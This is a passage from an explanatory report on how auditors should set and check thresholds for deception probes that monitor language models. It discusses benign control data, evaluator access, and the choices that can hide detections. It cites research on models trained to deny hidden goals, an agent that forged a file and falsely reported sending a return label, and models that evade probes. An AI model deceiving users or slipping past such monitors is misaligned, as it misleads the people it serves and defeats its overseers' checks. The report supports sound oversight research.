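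An audit is better if it both fixes a threshold in advance and publishes results at other thresholds. The fixed threshold gives the audit its decision rule, and the other results show whether the decision depended on the choice of threshold. Readers should know, for example, if a model passes at 1% but fails badly at 2%.

### What outside auditors have been promised

Tlaie and Farrell proposed in 2025 that outside evaluators get controlled access to models' internals, including hidden-layer activations. The largest public commitment to outside access came in September 2026, when Amodei pledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The team would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models and the training process. According to Outlook India's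 *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. This would include checking that a company uses the probe threshold it says it uses, but that is a smaller power than choosing a different threshold.

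The details came later and are still incomplete. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI executives signed in late September, includes independent evaluation, but The Indian Express reports that it leaves the method open.

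Anthropic's October statement to Reuters comes nearest to settling the question. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, evaluation criteria, conclusions and what they publish. A threshold is plausibly a method or a criterion, so on a natural reading these evaluators could set their own. Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from firms new to the work.

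METR has the fullest access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have office space at Anthropic and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Customer data and model architecture are off limits. To set a threshold on real traffic, METR might have to rely on Anthropic to run the probe on customers' conversations and report the scores. Without details of the architecture, METR might also struggle to judge whether the probe reads a suitable layer.

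OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of agreements that the company signed on 16 November with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them bear directly on thresholds:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. One of the four claims it will assess is that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, and its access includes monitoring systems and "flagged behaviors". If that means only the cases that crossed a threshold, Apollo would also need the scores below it to find out what the monitors missed.
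- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that existing monitors may have missed. It receives monitoring records and sets its own priorities within an agreed scope, which would seem to leave room for testing a lower threshold.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer explained that the team had raised a threshold to reduce flags, Apollo would need the attestation or its own proof before reporting this, but it could report that OpenAI had declined to attest. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that short pilots, with limits on whom the evaluators can talk to, fall well short of Altman's pledge.

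None of these company commitments, as announced or reported, specifies who sets a detector's threshold. They cover access, scope, redaction and publication, and an evaluator could have generous rights in all four areas and still receive a list of flags produced at a threshold the developer chose.

Legislation may make audits routine. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that a future law on frontier AI include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Illinois SB 315, which The Decoder lists among the transparency bills Anthropic has backed, provides for annual audits from 2028. An annual audit requirement does not in itself give the auditor control over a probe's threshold. Until the law or the standards auditors follow explicitly grant that control, the auditor has to negotiate for it before the work begins.

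## Which benign data should set the false-positive rate

An auditor who sets a probe's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate has to choose the benign data on which to measure that rate. The quantile rule works on any collection of benign scores, but different collections give different thresholds for the same probe. Researchers and developers have mainly used four kinds of benign data, and a "1% false-positive rate" means something different for each.

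| Benign control data | What a 1% false-positive rate means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Curated instructions, such as Alpaca or Dolly | The probe flags one in 100 answers to tidy, everyday tasks | The tasks rarely give a model any reason to lie |
| Real user traffic | The probe flags one in 100 responses to actual users | The developer holds the data, and few of the responses have known labels |
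| Honest answers to the same questions | The probe flags one in 100 truthful answers in the situation under audit | The sets are small, and somebody has to establish that the answers are honest |
| Harmless text about deception, such as role-play | The probe flags one in 100 harmless texts that resemble lying | Researchers disagree about whether a lie told in a role is harmless |

### How harder benign data moves the threshold

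In the worked example, benign responses had a mean score of 0 and lies had a mean score of 2. Suppose those benign responses are ordinary chat, and a second, harder group of honest responses scores closer to lies, such as truthful answers to an accusing question. This group has a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation of 1. The table shows the results of setting the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on chat, on the harder responses, or on a mixture of the two.

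| Benign control data | Threshold | Ordinary chat flagged | Harder honest responses flagged | Lies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 2.33 | 1% | 9% | 37% |
| 90% chat, 10% harder | 2.59 | 0.5% | 6% | 28% |
| Half chat, half harder | 3.08 | 0.1% | 2% | 14% |
| Harder responses only | 3.33 | 0.04% | 1% | 9% |

All four thresholds can be reported as having a "1% false-positive rate". Setting the threshold on the harder responses instead of chat cuts recall from 37% to 9%, and the probe then flags only 0.04% of ordinary chat. Even a few hard cases raise the threshold, because they supply many of the highest scores. In the second row, they make up a tenth of the control data but more than half of the flags.

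The right threshold depends on which transcripts the auditor is examining. For ordinary chat, a threshold of 3.33 leaves most of the reviewers' time unused, because they had agreed to read 1% of the honest transcripts and would receive only 0.04%. For the harder kind of transcript, a threshold of 2.33 flags 9.2% of the honest ones. An auditor who expected 1% and used the earlier formula for the share of deceptive transcripts would get an estimate of (0.092 − 0.01) / (0.37 − 0.01) = 23% for a model that had never lied.

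The AUROC also depends on the benign data. It is 0.92 against ordinary chat and 0.76 against the harder responses, so a report should name the benign data beside the AUROC too.

The table assumes that lies have a mean score of 2 in every setting, which may be too pessimistic. An accusing question might raise the scores of honest and deceptive answers alike. If it raised both by 1, lies in response to such questions would have a mean of 3, and the 3.33 threshold would catch 37% of them. Setting the threshold on harder control data would then not reduce recall in the setting the data came from. To check whether this happens, the auditor needs both lies and honest answers from the same setting.

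Face recognition has the same problem. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) found that a nominal false match rate of 0.1% gave a threshold of 0.492 on one set of synthetic faces and 0.640 on another.

### Curated prompts and real traffic

The most detailed measurements of this effect come from jailbreak detectors, not deception detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors on four open-weight chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of attack. One was a linear probe. Another, MTK, compares a prompt with stored benign and malicious examples at each layer. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model's weights, and HiddenDetect checks for internal signals associated with refusing a request.

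The researchers set each detector's threshold at a 5% budget on 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions similar to Alpaca. They then applied it to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, which both contain messages that real people sent to chatbots. For comparison, they set another threshold on about 1,000 separate ToxicChat prompts. The linear probe gave these results, with detection averaged over the twelve families:

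| Model | Benign ToxicChat prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

With the Dolly threshold, the probe's false-positive rate was 2.5 to 4 times its 5% budget on every model. The high detection rates in the third column came with those extra false flags. The ToxicChat threshold lowered the false-positive rate on held-out ToxicChat prompts to about 3% to 5%, but it also lowered detection by 20 to 36 percentage points. At a 1% budget set on ToxicChat, the probe detected 19% to 42% of attacks, depending on the model, and none of the other three detectors detected more than 42% on any model.

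Most of the other detectors also flagged too much real traffic. MTK's false-positive rate on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%. On WildChat, thresholds set on Dolly produced false-positive rates above the budget in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model, including those with a simple baseline that flags unusual text. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged only 1.6% of the benign prompts. Thresholds set on curated data were therefore usually too low here, but they can also be too high.

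The small sample of 200 prompts explains little of this. The researchers calculated that sampling error could plausibly raise the realised rate to about 9%, but most of the combinations exceeded that on ToxicChat. When they set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly one, MTK still flagged fewer benign prompts than it did with the Dolly threshold.

Training data accounts for part of the gap. The researchers trained the linear probe on 800 benign examples, 300 of them from Dolly. They set the threshold on different Dolly prompts, but these were similar in style and tended to score low. There must be other causes too, because GradSafe exceeded its budget on all four models with no Dolly prompts among its reference examples. Still, an auditor has good reason to ask which benign data the developer used in training and to set the threshold on data from other sources.

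A shift like this multiplies the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the budget is stricter. If scores on both datasets were normally distributed with equal spread, a false-positive rate of 19.8% instead of 5% would mean that ToxicChat prompts score 0.8 standard deviations higher than Dolly prompts on average. A 1% threshold set on Dolly would then flag about 6% of ToxicChat prompts, which is six times the budget, compared with four times at the 5% threshold.

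The steepest change was in MTK's detection of the adversarial-string attacks described earlier on Llama-2, which rose from 11.4% to 100% as the realised false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. On a test set of 500 benign prompts, those rates correspond to 27 and 38 false flags, a difference of only 11 prompts. The attacks in this set repeat one underlying request with different strings, which may help explain why their scores cluster so tightly. But when Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 attacks from distinct requests, detection at the 5% budget was almost the same, at 11.2%.

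In such a case, the finding can depend on the size of the benign sample. If a threshold is set for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts, the realised rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Two auditors who drew different samples of 200 from the same traffic could easily end up on opposite sides of the jump and report opposite results about the same detector.

These figures may not apply to deception probes. A deception probe scores the model's text rather than the user's, so the shift between curated and real text could be larger or smaller than it is for a jailbreak detector. Honesty is also harder to label than harmlessness, and an auditor who treats all real traffic as honest is assuming part of what the audit should test.

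### Honest answers to the same questions

A probe can score highly on a question about hidden motives just because of the topic. Curated instructions and ordinary traffic contain too few such questions to reveal this, so auditors should ask the same model questions of the same form that it has no reason to answer falsely.

Cooney and colleagues built question sets of this kind for model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known hidden behaviour. One was trained to believe that the user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. The control questions are about the user's age or hair colour, which the model really doesn't know. The set has 78 questions about gender and 80 controls. With one answer per control, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate would depend only on the highest control score. Sampling several answers per question helps less than it seems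 to, because answers to the same question tend to get similar scores.

Cooney and colleagues used the controls to measure accuracy, but set their probes' thresholds on Alpaca. On the model organisms, the rebuilt deception probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, but its median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged) was only 0.52, which is close to guessing. The strict 1% false-positive rate could by itself account for nearly all of this gap. If scores followed two normal distributions with an AUROC of 0.75, a threshold that flagged exactly 1% of honest answers would give recall of only 8.5% and balanced accuracy of 0.54. The result therefore does not show that Alpaca was the wrong choice.

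*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at the safety research group FAR.AI, offers the closest match between threshold and question. The researchers asked eight model organisms about hidden goals, some of which each model had and some of which it lacked. A model that denies having a goal it lacks is telling the truth in much the same words it would use to lie. For each model, the researchers found the threshold that would flag 2% of these honest denials. At that threshold, the probe caught 94% of the false denials from a model that had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company.

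Even this careful design may understate the false-positive rate. To get clean labels, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only honest denials that a separate monitor of the model's written reasoning did not flag. The denials they dropped may have been honest but unusual, and may have scored higher on the probe than the ones they kept. If so, the probe would flag more than 2% of all honest denials.

It can also be hard to decide which of the same model's statements count as honest. Its training linked the hidden goal to business customers only. When its instructions describe the user as a free customer, it behaves like the original model, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials of the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in this role, may in some sense believe that it has no such goal. An auditor who accepts that interpretation could add these denials to the benign controls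 instead of counting them as lies that the probe mostly missed.

### Agents that report on their own work

For agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, the matching benign data is the same task without the pressure to deceive. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 477 tasks with a version that lacks this pressure. The tasks are everyday ones, such as returning purchases and sorting email, and the pressure may come from a conflicting instruction, a corrupted file or a limit on searches.

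Pressure-free runs would make good controls, but they leave out honest reports of failure. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label and found that the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and reported that it had sent the label. The honest agent had met the same obstacle and had the same opportunity to lie, so its report is a better control than one from a run in which nothing went wrong. Zhang and colleagues label honestly reported failures separately from deception, which would make such reports easy to collect.

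The control runs should come from the model under audit. Zhang and colleagues trained their probes by replaying transcripts from other companies' models through a single open-weight model. These probes score the activations of the model reading the transcript rather than the model that wrote it, and a threshold set on one model may not suit the other.

Hollinsworth and colleagues set thresholds on agents' individual steps. They gave some agents a hidden side task and scored every step of every run. The threshold was the 99th percentile of the harmless steps, which included all the steps of honest runs and the steps of the other runs before the agent began the side task. Two features of this choice affect what the 1% means:

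- The rate applies to steps. As with tokens and whole responses, the share of honest runs with at least one flag would be higher.
- The researchers set the threshold on the same steps on which they reported recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The rate is therefore exact by construction, and it may be higher on a new task.

The early steps of a run with a side task are also unusual controls, because the agent has already received the hidden instruction and may be planning to follow it. If those steps score higher than steps from honest runs, using them as controls raises the threshold.

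### Role-play and fiction

Deception probes are known to flag stories. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) retrained the 2025 deception probe on Gemma 2, a small open-weight model, and found that it flagged many harmless passages of fiction. They also describe a case in which the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about faulty software before two fatal crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to telling the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

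If the auditor sets the threshold on material like this, the probe will flag few stories, but it will probably miss more lies elsewhere, as in the bottom row of the first calculation. The same sort of text can also be labeled deceptive in one evaluation and benign in another. Cooney and colleagues' replication counted its role-playing scenarios as deceptive. They add that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case its statement is not a lie under their definition.

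It is usually better to exclude role-play from the data used to set the threshold and to report separately how often the probe flags it. If a probe flags 1% of matched honest answers but 15% of fiction, for example, readers can then give less weight to flags on fiction. In an audit of a product that people use mainly for storytelling, however, role-play is the ordinary traffic and belongs in the threshold data.

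Auditors still have to choose which benign data to use even if they subtract a baseline from the scores. Natarajan and colleagues present scores relative to the median score on Alpaca, which makes different probes easier to compare. But the median describes a typical benign response, while the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the highest-scoring 1% of benign responses. Two benign datasets can therefore have the same median and very different thresholds.

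### Lies in the benign set

A benign set may contain lies mislabelled as honest. These lies tend to score high, which raises the threshold. Suppose that ten of 1,000 control responses are lies that outscore every honest response. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate then sits at the lowest-scoring of those lies, so all ten apparent false positives are mislabelled lies and the probe flags none of the honest responses.

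With the overlapping scores of the worked example, the effect is more gradual:

| Share of the benign set that is really deceptive | Threshold at a 1% budget | Honest chat flagged | Lies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.33 | 1% | 37% |
| 1% | 2.46 | 0.7% | 32% |
| 5% | 2.95 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 13% | 3.44 | 0.03% | 7% |

The 13% in the last row comes from Cooney and colleagues' check of a dataset from Liars' Bench, a public benchmark for lie detectors. In this dataset, models answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. An automated reviewer disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 13% of the samples labelled honest. Those samples may still be honest, because a model can believe its wrong answer, and it may then score no higher than usual. The last row is therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate of the damage in that dataset.

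Even a small share of lies in the benign set can lower recall. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data of 163,016 transcripts are wrong, which is low for a dataset of that size. If a benign set contained that share of lies, recall in the worked example would fall from 37% to about 33%.

Contamination by lies has little effect on real traffic if lies are rare. In the deployment example, the model told 100 lies in ten million responses, too few to noticeably move a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, even if nobody removed them. The auditor cannot assume that lies are rare, but can check by having people examine a random sample. If 300 responses contain no lies, the true share is probably below 1%, provided that the reviewers could have recognised a lie. Contamination is a greater danger in sets built from situations that provoke lying, because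 many of the answers are deceptive and a small error in sorting them leaves a large share of lies among the controls.

The auditor should not clean the control set by deleting the highest-scoring responses. Suppose all 1,000 control responses are honest and the auditor drops the top ten as probable mistakes. A threshold set to flag 1% of the remaining responses would flag about 2% of all the honest responses, twice the rate the report claims. Reviewers can avoid this by checking labels without seeing the probe scores, using other evidence such as tool logs or the model's answers to the same question under neutral conditions.

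### Comparing thresholds across benign sources

An auditor can test how much the choice of benign data matters by setting the threshold separately on each source. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, describe such a check in an evaluation of their own company's product. It detects jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read. They chose one threshold for the product from 16 public datasets combined, and for each dataset s they also found the threshold that gives the same false-positive rate on that dataset alone. They summarise the differences as:

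spread = standard deviation of (T_s − T) across the datasets

Here T is the common threshold and T_s is the threshold for dataset s. A small spread suggests that a single threshold suits all the sources, and a large spread suggests that it is wrong for some of them.

The idea is sound, but the formula misses any error in T that is the same for every source, because subtracting the same T from every T_s does not change the standard deviation. If every source needed a threshold 0.5 higher than T, the standard deviation would be zero even though the probe exceeded its false-positive budget on every source. This is unlikely when T comes from the same datasets, as it does here, but it could easily happen when an auditor tests a threshold that the developer set on other data. The auditor should report each difference T_s − T, or at least the average and the largest.

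Differences between thresholds are also hard to interpret because their importance depends on how many scores lie between the thresholds. Goehausen and Sousa trained five versions of their detector on different parts of the data. The best threshold on a combined measure of precision and recall ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet performance stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%, presumably because few scores fell between those thresholds. In the MTK case, however, a small shift in the threshold changed the detection of one family almost completely.

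The realised false-positive rate on each source avoids this difficulty, and readers can calculate it for two entirely benign datasets from Goehausen and Sousa's results. Their common threshold flags 1% of benign items pooled across all the datasets, but 1.4% of a general benign set and 2.7% of NotInject, which tests whether detectors are overcautious. A pooled rate of 1% can therefore hide a source with a rate nearly three times as high.

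The check is less reliable on small sources, and it cannot be run on datasets that contain only attacks, because computing a false-positive rate requires benign examples.

### Matching the data to the audit question

The benign controls should be honest but otherwise match the cases under audit as closely as possible. The right controls therefore depend on what the auditor wants to know.

| Audit question | Benign data for the threshold |
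|---|---|
| How often would the probe flag honest answers to customers? | Recent traffic from the product, with people checking a random sample |
| Does the model lie about a particular goal or behaviour? | The same model's honest answers to questions of the same form |
| Does an agent misreport its work? | Its runs without pressure, and runs in which it failed and said so |
| Is a new probe better than an old one? | One public set for both probes, ideally one that neither developer used in training |

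Public sets such as Alpaca best suit the last question, because anyone can repeat the comparison. They suit the others less well, because a model answering a tidy instruction is in a very different situation from a model answering an accusation. Hollinsworth and colleagues report some of the strongest results on matched controls, but they still warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments.

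Whether an auditor should set a new threshold depends on the claim under audit. If a company claims that its deployed probe would catch a lying agent, the auditor should keep the company's threshold, because changing it would mean no longer testing the monitor that runs in the product. The auditor should then use the specially matched data to measure the false-positive rate at that threshold and, if labelled lies are available, recall. If the company claims instead that its model does not lie, the probe is only a tool for testing that claim, and the auditor can choose the threshold that suits the test.

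Many audits will mix several kinds of transcript, and a single threshold will then produce more false flags on some kinds than on others. When half the controls in the worked example were ordinary chat and half were harder, the probe flagged 0.1% of the chat and 2% of the harder responses, so reviewers would spend nearly all their time on the harder half. Separate thresholds of 2.33 for chat and 3.33 for the harder responses would flag 1% of each and raise recall for lies told in ordinary chat from 14% to 37%. The auditor has to sort the transcripts by something other than their scores, such as the test that produced them, and fix the groups before anyone runs the probe, so that nobody can choose groups to get a particular result.

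## How a threshold choice can hide detections

A developer can publish a report in which every number is correct and still leave out lies that its probe scored highly. Five choices can cause this, and each leaves the auditor different evidence.

| Choice | What the auditor sees | Disclosure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A budget stricter than the audit needs | Few flags or none, and nothing about scores just below the threshold | The scores, or recall at several false-positive budgets |
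| Benign data that score high | Fewer false alarms on ordinary responses than the budget implies | The name of the benign dataset, and the realised false-positive rate on a second one |
| An undisclosed scoring unit | A "99th percentile" threshold that does not flag 1% of the benign responses it came from | The scoring code, and the number of benign responses flagged |
| A threshold chosen after the results | A single threshold with no date or reason, perhaps just above a group of high scores | A dated record of the threshold and of every alternative tried |
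| Recall averaged over categories | One high recall figure | Recall and the number of cases in each category |

A developer can make any of these choices by accident, so the trace alone does not establish an intent to conceal.

### A budget stricter than the audit needs

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, not deception probes. One detection pipeline had a recall of 26% with a 1% limit on the false-positive rate, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. A report at the 1% limit would therefore omit more than half of the frauds that the pipeline catches at 20%. In an audit of 200 honest sessions, the 20% limit would produce about 40 false flags, which would take 20 hours to read at half an hour each.

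When scores are coarse, a strict limit on false positives can hide every detection. In two of the benchmark's three measurements, so many legitimate sessions had the highest score that the only threshold with a false-positive rate strictly under 1% lay above every score in the data and would have blocked nothing. The researchers instead accepted, and reported, rates of 1.9% and 1.5%. A developer that kept strictly to its 1% limit would have reported no detections, and an auditor without the scores could not have told whether there was anything to detect.

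A linear probe rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so this problem mainly affects other detectors, such as a language model that grades responses from 0 to 10. Cooney and colleagues used a judge like this alongside their probes and chose, by rule of thumb, to count a grade of 8 or more as a lie.

### Benign data that score high

A false-positive budget can look reasonable and still put the threshold far too high for the transcripts under audit. In the earlier example, the threshold was set to flag 1% of honest answers to accusing questions. At that threshold, the probe caught 9% of lies and flagged only 0.04% of ordinary chat.

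A threshold that hides detections also produces too few false alarms. Suppose the auditor checks how many of 300 honest chat responses the probe flags. If the true false-positive rate is 1%, it should flag about three, and the chance of no flags is only 5%. With 1,000 responses, that chance falls to about one in 23,000. An auditor who sees no flags should ask which benign data the developer used to set the threshold.

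A threshold can produce many false alarms and still be too high to catch lies. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents that compares texts for similarity and does not read activations. The researchers raised its threshold until it flagged none of 192 benign replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol. At that threshold, the guardrail still flagged 7.8% of Luna's replies and 35.9% of Sol's on new kinds of benign request. It also caught only 1 of the 19 Luna cases it was meant to catch, down from 11 before the change. An auditor who saw only the number of flags might have concluded that the guardrail was too sensitive.

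### An undisclosed scoring unit

An unstated convention can change a result. The clearest evidence is a mismatch that Cooney and colleagues found in the code of the 2025 deception probe. The code set the threshold on pooled tokens but applied it to response averages. Correcting this cut recall on the role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%, which raised the share of lies missed from 4% to 26.8%.

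The error inflated detection rather than hiding it, and it was discovered because the original researchers had released their code. If a developer had published only the phrase "99th percentile of benign data", outsiders would have had no way to find the error.

Cooney and colleagues do not explain why the corrected threshold was higher. They write that one might not expect the difference to matter much, but add that the original researchers had found threshold selection highly unstable, and that small changes, such as using a different layer, caused large swings in recall.

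The earlier suggestion that long responses dominated the pool is an inference, but an example shows how this could raise the threshold when the method changes. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 benign responses are 300 tokens long, with token scores that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 20 are five tokens long, and their average scores are spread around 3. These short responses contribute 100 of about 294,000 tokens, too few to affect the 99th percentile of the pooled token scores, which is about 2.33. But they make up 2% of the responses, so the tenth-highest response average belongs to one of them. Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of response averages therefore raises it to about 3, and lies with averages between 2.33 and 3 are no longer flagged.

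In this illustration, the pooled threshold flags 2% of benign responses instead of 1%. Cooney and colleagues do not give the corresponding rate for the 2025 probe, but it could have been much higher. If that probe's benign and deceptive scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the fall in recall would mean that the threshold rose by about 1.1 standard deviations, and the original threshold would have flagged about 12% of benign responses.

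The same mistake can also hide nearly every lie if averaging narrows the spread of scores. Suppose benign scores have a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for tokens but only 0.3 for response averages, and deceptive responses average 1 point higher with the same 0.3 spread. A 1% threshold set on response averages would be 0.70 and catch 84% of the lies. The pooled token threshold would be 2.33 and catch practically none, yet the developer could still accurately describe it as the 99th percentile of benign scores. An auditor with the benign responses' scores could find the error without seeing any code, because none of those responses would reach a threshold that should flag 1% of them.

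### How token scores become a flag

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which is about high-stakes conversations, not deception, lists several of the many ways developers can combine token scores. Suppose a 100-token response contains a ten-token lie in the middle, and each token of the lie scores 4 while every other token scores 0.

| Scoring rule | Score of the response |
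|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.4 |
| Last token | 0 |
| Highest token | 4 |
| Highest average over ten consecutive tokens | 4 |
| Softmax, an average that gives high-scoring tokens more weight (temperature 1) | 3.4 |

A threshold of 2.33 would flag the response under three of these rules and pass it under the other two, although in practice each rule should have its own threshold.

Researchers can legitimately set a threshold on tokens if they say so and apply it to token scores. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), a study of how language models represent concepts, sets one threshold at a quantile of the scores of tokens that carry a concept, and compares it with the highest token score in each sample. For the main results, the researchers tuned a different threshold on labels for whole samples. They describe both procedures, so readers can tell which threshold goes with which result.

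Some monitors also require several flagged tokens in a row before raising an alarm. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a study of alarms for failures such as a model getting stuck in a loop, shows that response-level results can hide the effect of this rule. The researchers altered a probe's token scores but kept the highest score in every response, so the AUROC and the threshold for a single-token alarm stayed the same. In one version, they set all the remaining scores to the minimum. Each response then had at most one flagged token at that threshold, so a monitor that required four in a row would never raise an alarm. An auditor checking a live monitor therefore needs to know the rule for consecutive flags as well as the threshold.

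A probe that detects deception well in whole responses may also detect it poorly in single statements. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, concluded this about the probes from the original 2025 study after testing them on five datasets. Averaging over the whole response was one of the two strongest methods, with an average AUROC of 0.94, and caught 97% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate on control data. Methods that read a single token, such as the final "No" when the model answers whether it is being deceptive, did worse.

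If a developer reports that its probe flagged none of a model's claims about its own goals, the 97% figure offers little support, because it applies to responses rather than statements. The auditor should therefore ask for recall measured on labelled statements.

Whole-response scoring has a weakness too, since honest text can dilute a lie. If a 50-token lie has an average score of 3 and the model adds 50 honest tokens that average 0, the response averages 1.5 and falls below a threshold of 2.33. Parrack and colleagues built one of their datasets to test this effect by surrounding deceptive claims with many honest ones. They also tried averaging over only the critical claim, but averaging over the whole response still performed better across the five datasets. An auditor therefore cannot assume that scoring a smaller part of the response will catch the lies that whole-response scoring misses.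 Auditors can check for dilution by comparing scores for long and short responses that contain the same lie.

### A threshold chosen after the results

A developer that sees the scores before choosing a budget can look for a conventional one at which the probe flags no lies. Suppose the audited responses include five lies, with scores distributed as in the worked example. If the budget is fixed at 1% in advance, the probe misses all five about 10% of the time. If the developer can choose among 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% afterwards, this rises to about 47%, the same as for 0.1% alone, because any lie missed at a looser budget is also missed at 0.1%. A developer willing to defend an unusual budget can always avoid flagging any lies by placing the threshold just above the highest-scoring one.

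Choosing a threshold after seeing the results can also make a detector look better than it is, so an absence of flags seems more reassuring than it should. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, using pooled data on 44,503 participants from 100 studies of a depression questionnaire. They simulated 1,000 studies at each of several sample sizes, and in each one picked the cut-off that maximised sensitivity (recall) plus specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared).

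In depression screening studies with 100 participants, choosing the cut-off from the study's own data overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points. With 1,000 participants, the overstatement was 1.8 points. Fixing the cut-off in advance removed the bias. About a tenth of the participants had major depression, so a study of 100 contained only about ten cases. An auditor with ten or twenty known lies has a similarly small number of positive cases, although the size of the bias would depend on the probe's scores and on how the auditor picked the threshold.

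Researchers can introduce a similar bias by choosing which cut-offs to report. A conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* compared published results for the same questionnaire with the underlying patient data from 13 studies. Eleven of the studies had published results at the standard cut-off, and the combined sensitivity there was about right. Only three to six had published results at each of the other cut-offs, and the combined sensitivities were off by 5% to 15%. Requiring every audit to report results at a standard budget would leave less room for this selection, even if the auditor added other budgets.

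Medicine also has disclosure rules that an audit could borrow. The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a branch of dentistry, require researchers to define each cut-off, give the reason for it and state whether they fixed it beforehand or chose it while exploring the data. STARD 2015, a general checklist for studies of medical tests, also requires a definition of the cut-offs. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* notes that reporting became more complete after the first version of STARD appeared, though the checklist may not have been the cause.

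A statement that the threshold was fixed in advance is useful only if somebody can check it, which is why the threshold is deposited, as described earlier. Reporting results at other thresholds also helps. *Dichotomization*, an article on splitting continuous measurements into two groups, warns that the cut-off's influence is "invisible to the reader" when researchers present results for only one cut-off and do not discuss how they chose it.

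### Recall averaged over categories

A probe can miss a whole category of deception and still have a high average recall. With twelve categories of equal weight, a probe that catches every case in eleven and none in the twelfth has an average recall of 92%. The jailbreak probe mentioned near the beginning, which caught only 0.2% of one attack family, could still have an acceptable average recall over all twelve families.

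An auditor can work out how bad the hidden category might be. If K categories have equal weight and an average recall of R, then:

lowest possible recall in any category = K × R − (K − 1)

Parrack and colleagues found an average recall of 97% over five datasets. If each dataset counted equally, recall was at least 85% on every dataset, because recall on the other four could not exceed 100%. An average of 80% or less could mean that the probe missed every lie in one of the five datasets.

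When the average instead gives each case equal weight, the result depends on the mix of cases. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that its probes detected a model called the Liar at rates of 96% to 100%. As the title indicates, they missed another model, the Fanatic. A fanatic in the ordinary sense means what it says, so a probe trained on lies may have little to detect. A probe that caught 98% of liars and no fanatics would have an overall recall of 88% on a test set with nine liars for every fanatic, but 49% on a set with equal numbers of each.

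Research summaries can hide a weak category in the same way. Parrack and colleagues found that a monitor with access to probe scores generally did better than one that read only the text, but on deliberately sabotaged code it did better without the scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the study in one line, as part of the evidence that probes match or outperform text-only monitors on many tasks. That line is fair, but it leaves out the result on sabotaged code, which an auditor reviewing a coding agent would need to know.

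A report should also give the number of cases beside each separate figure. A measured recall of 100% on three lies is compatible with a true recall of 40%, because a probe that catches 40% of such lies would catch all three about 6% of the time.

### What "no flags" means

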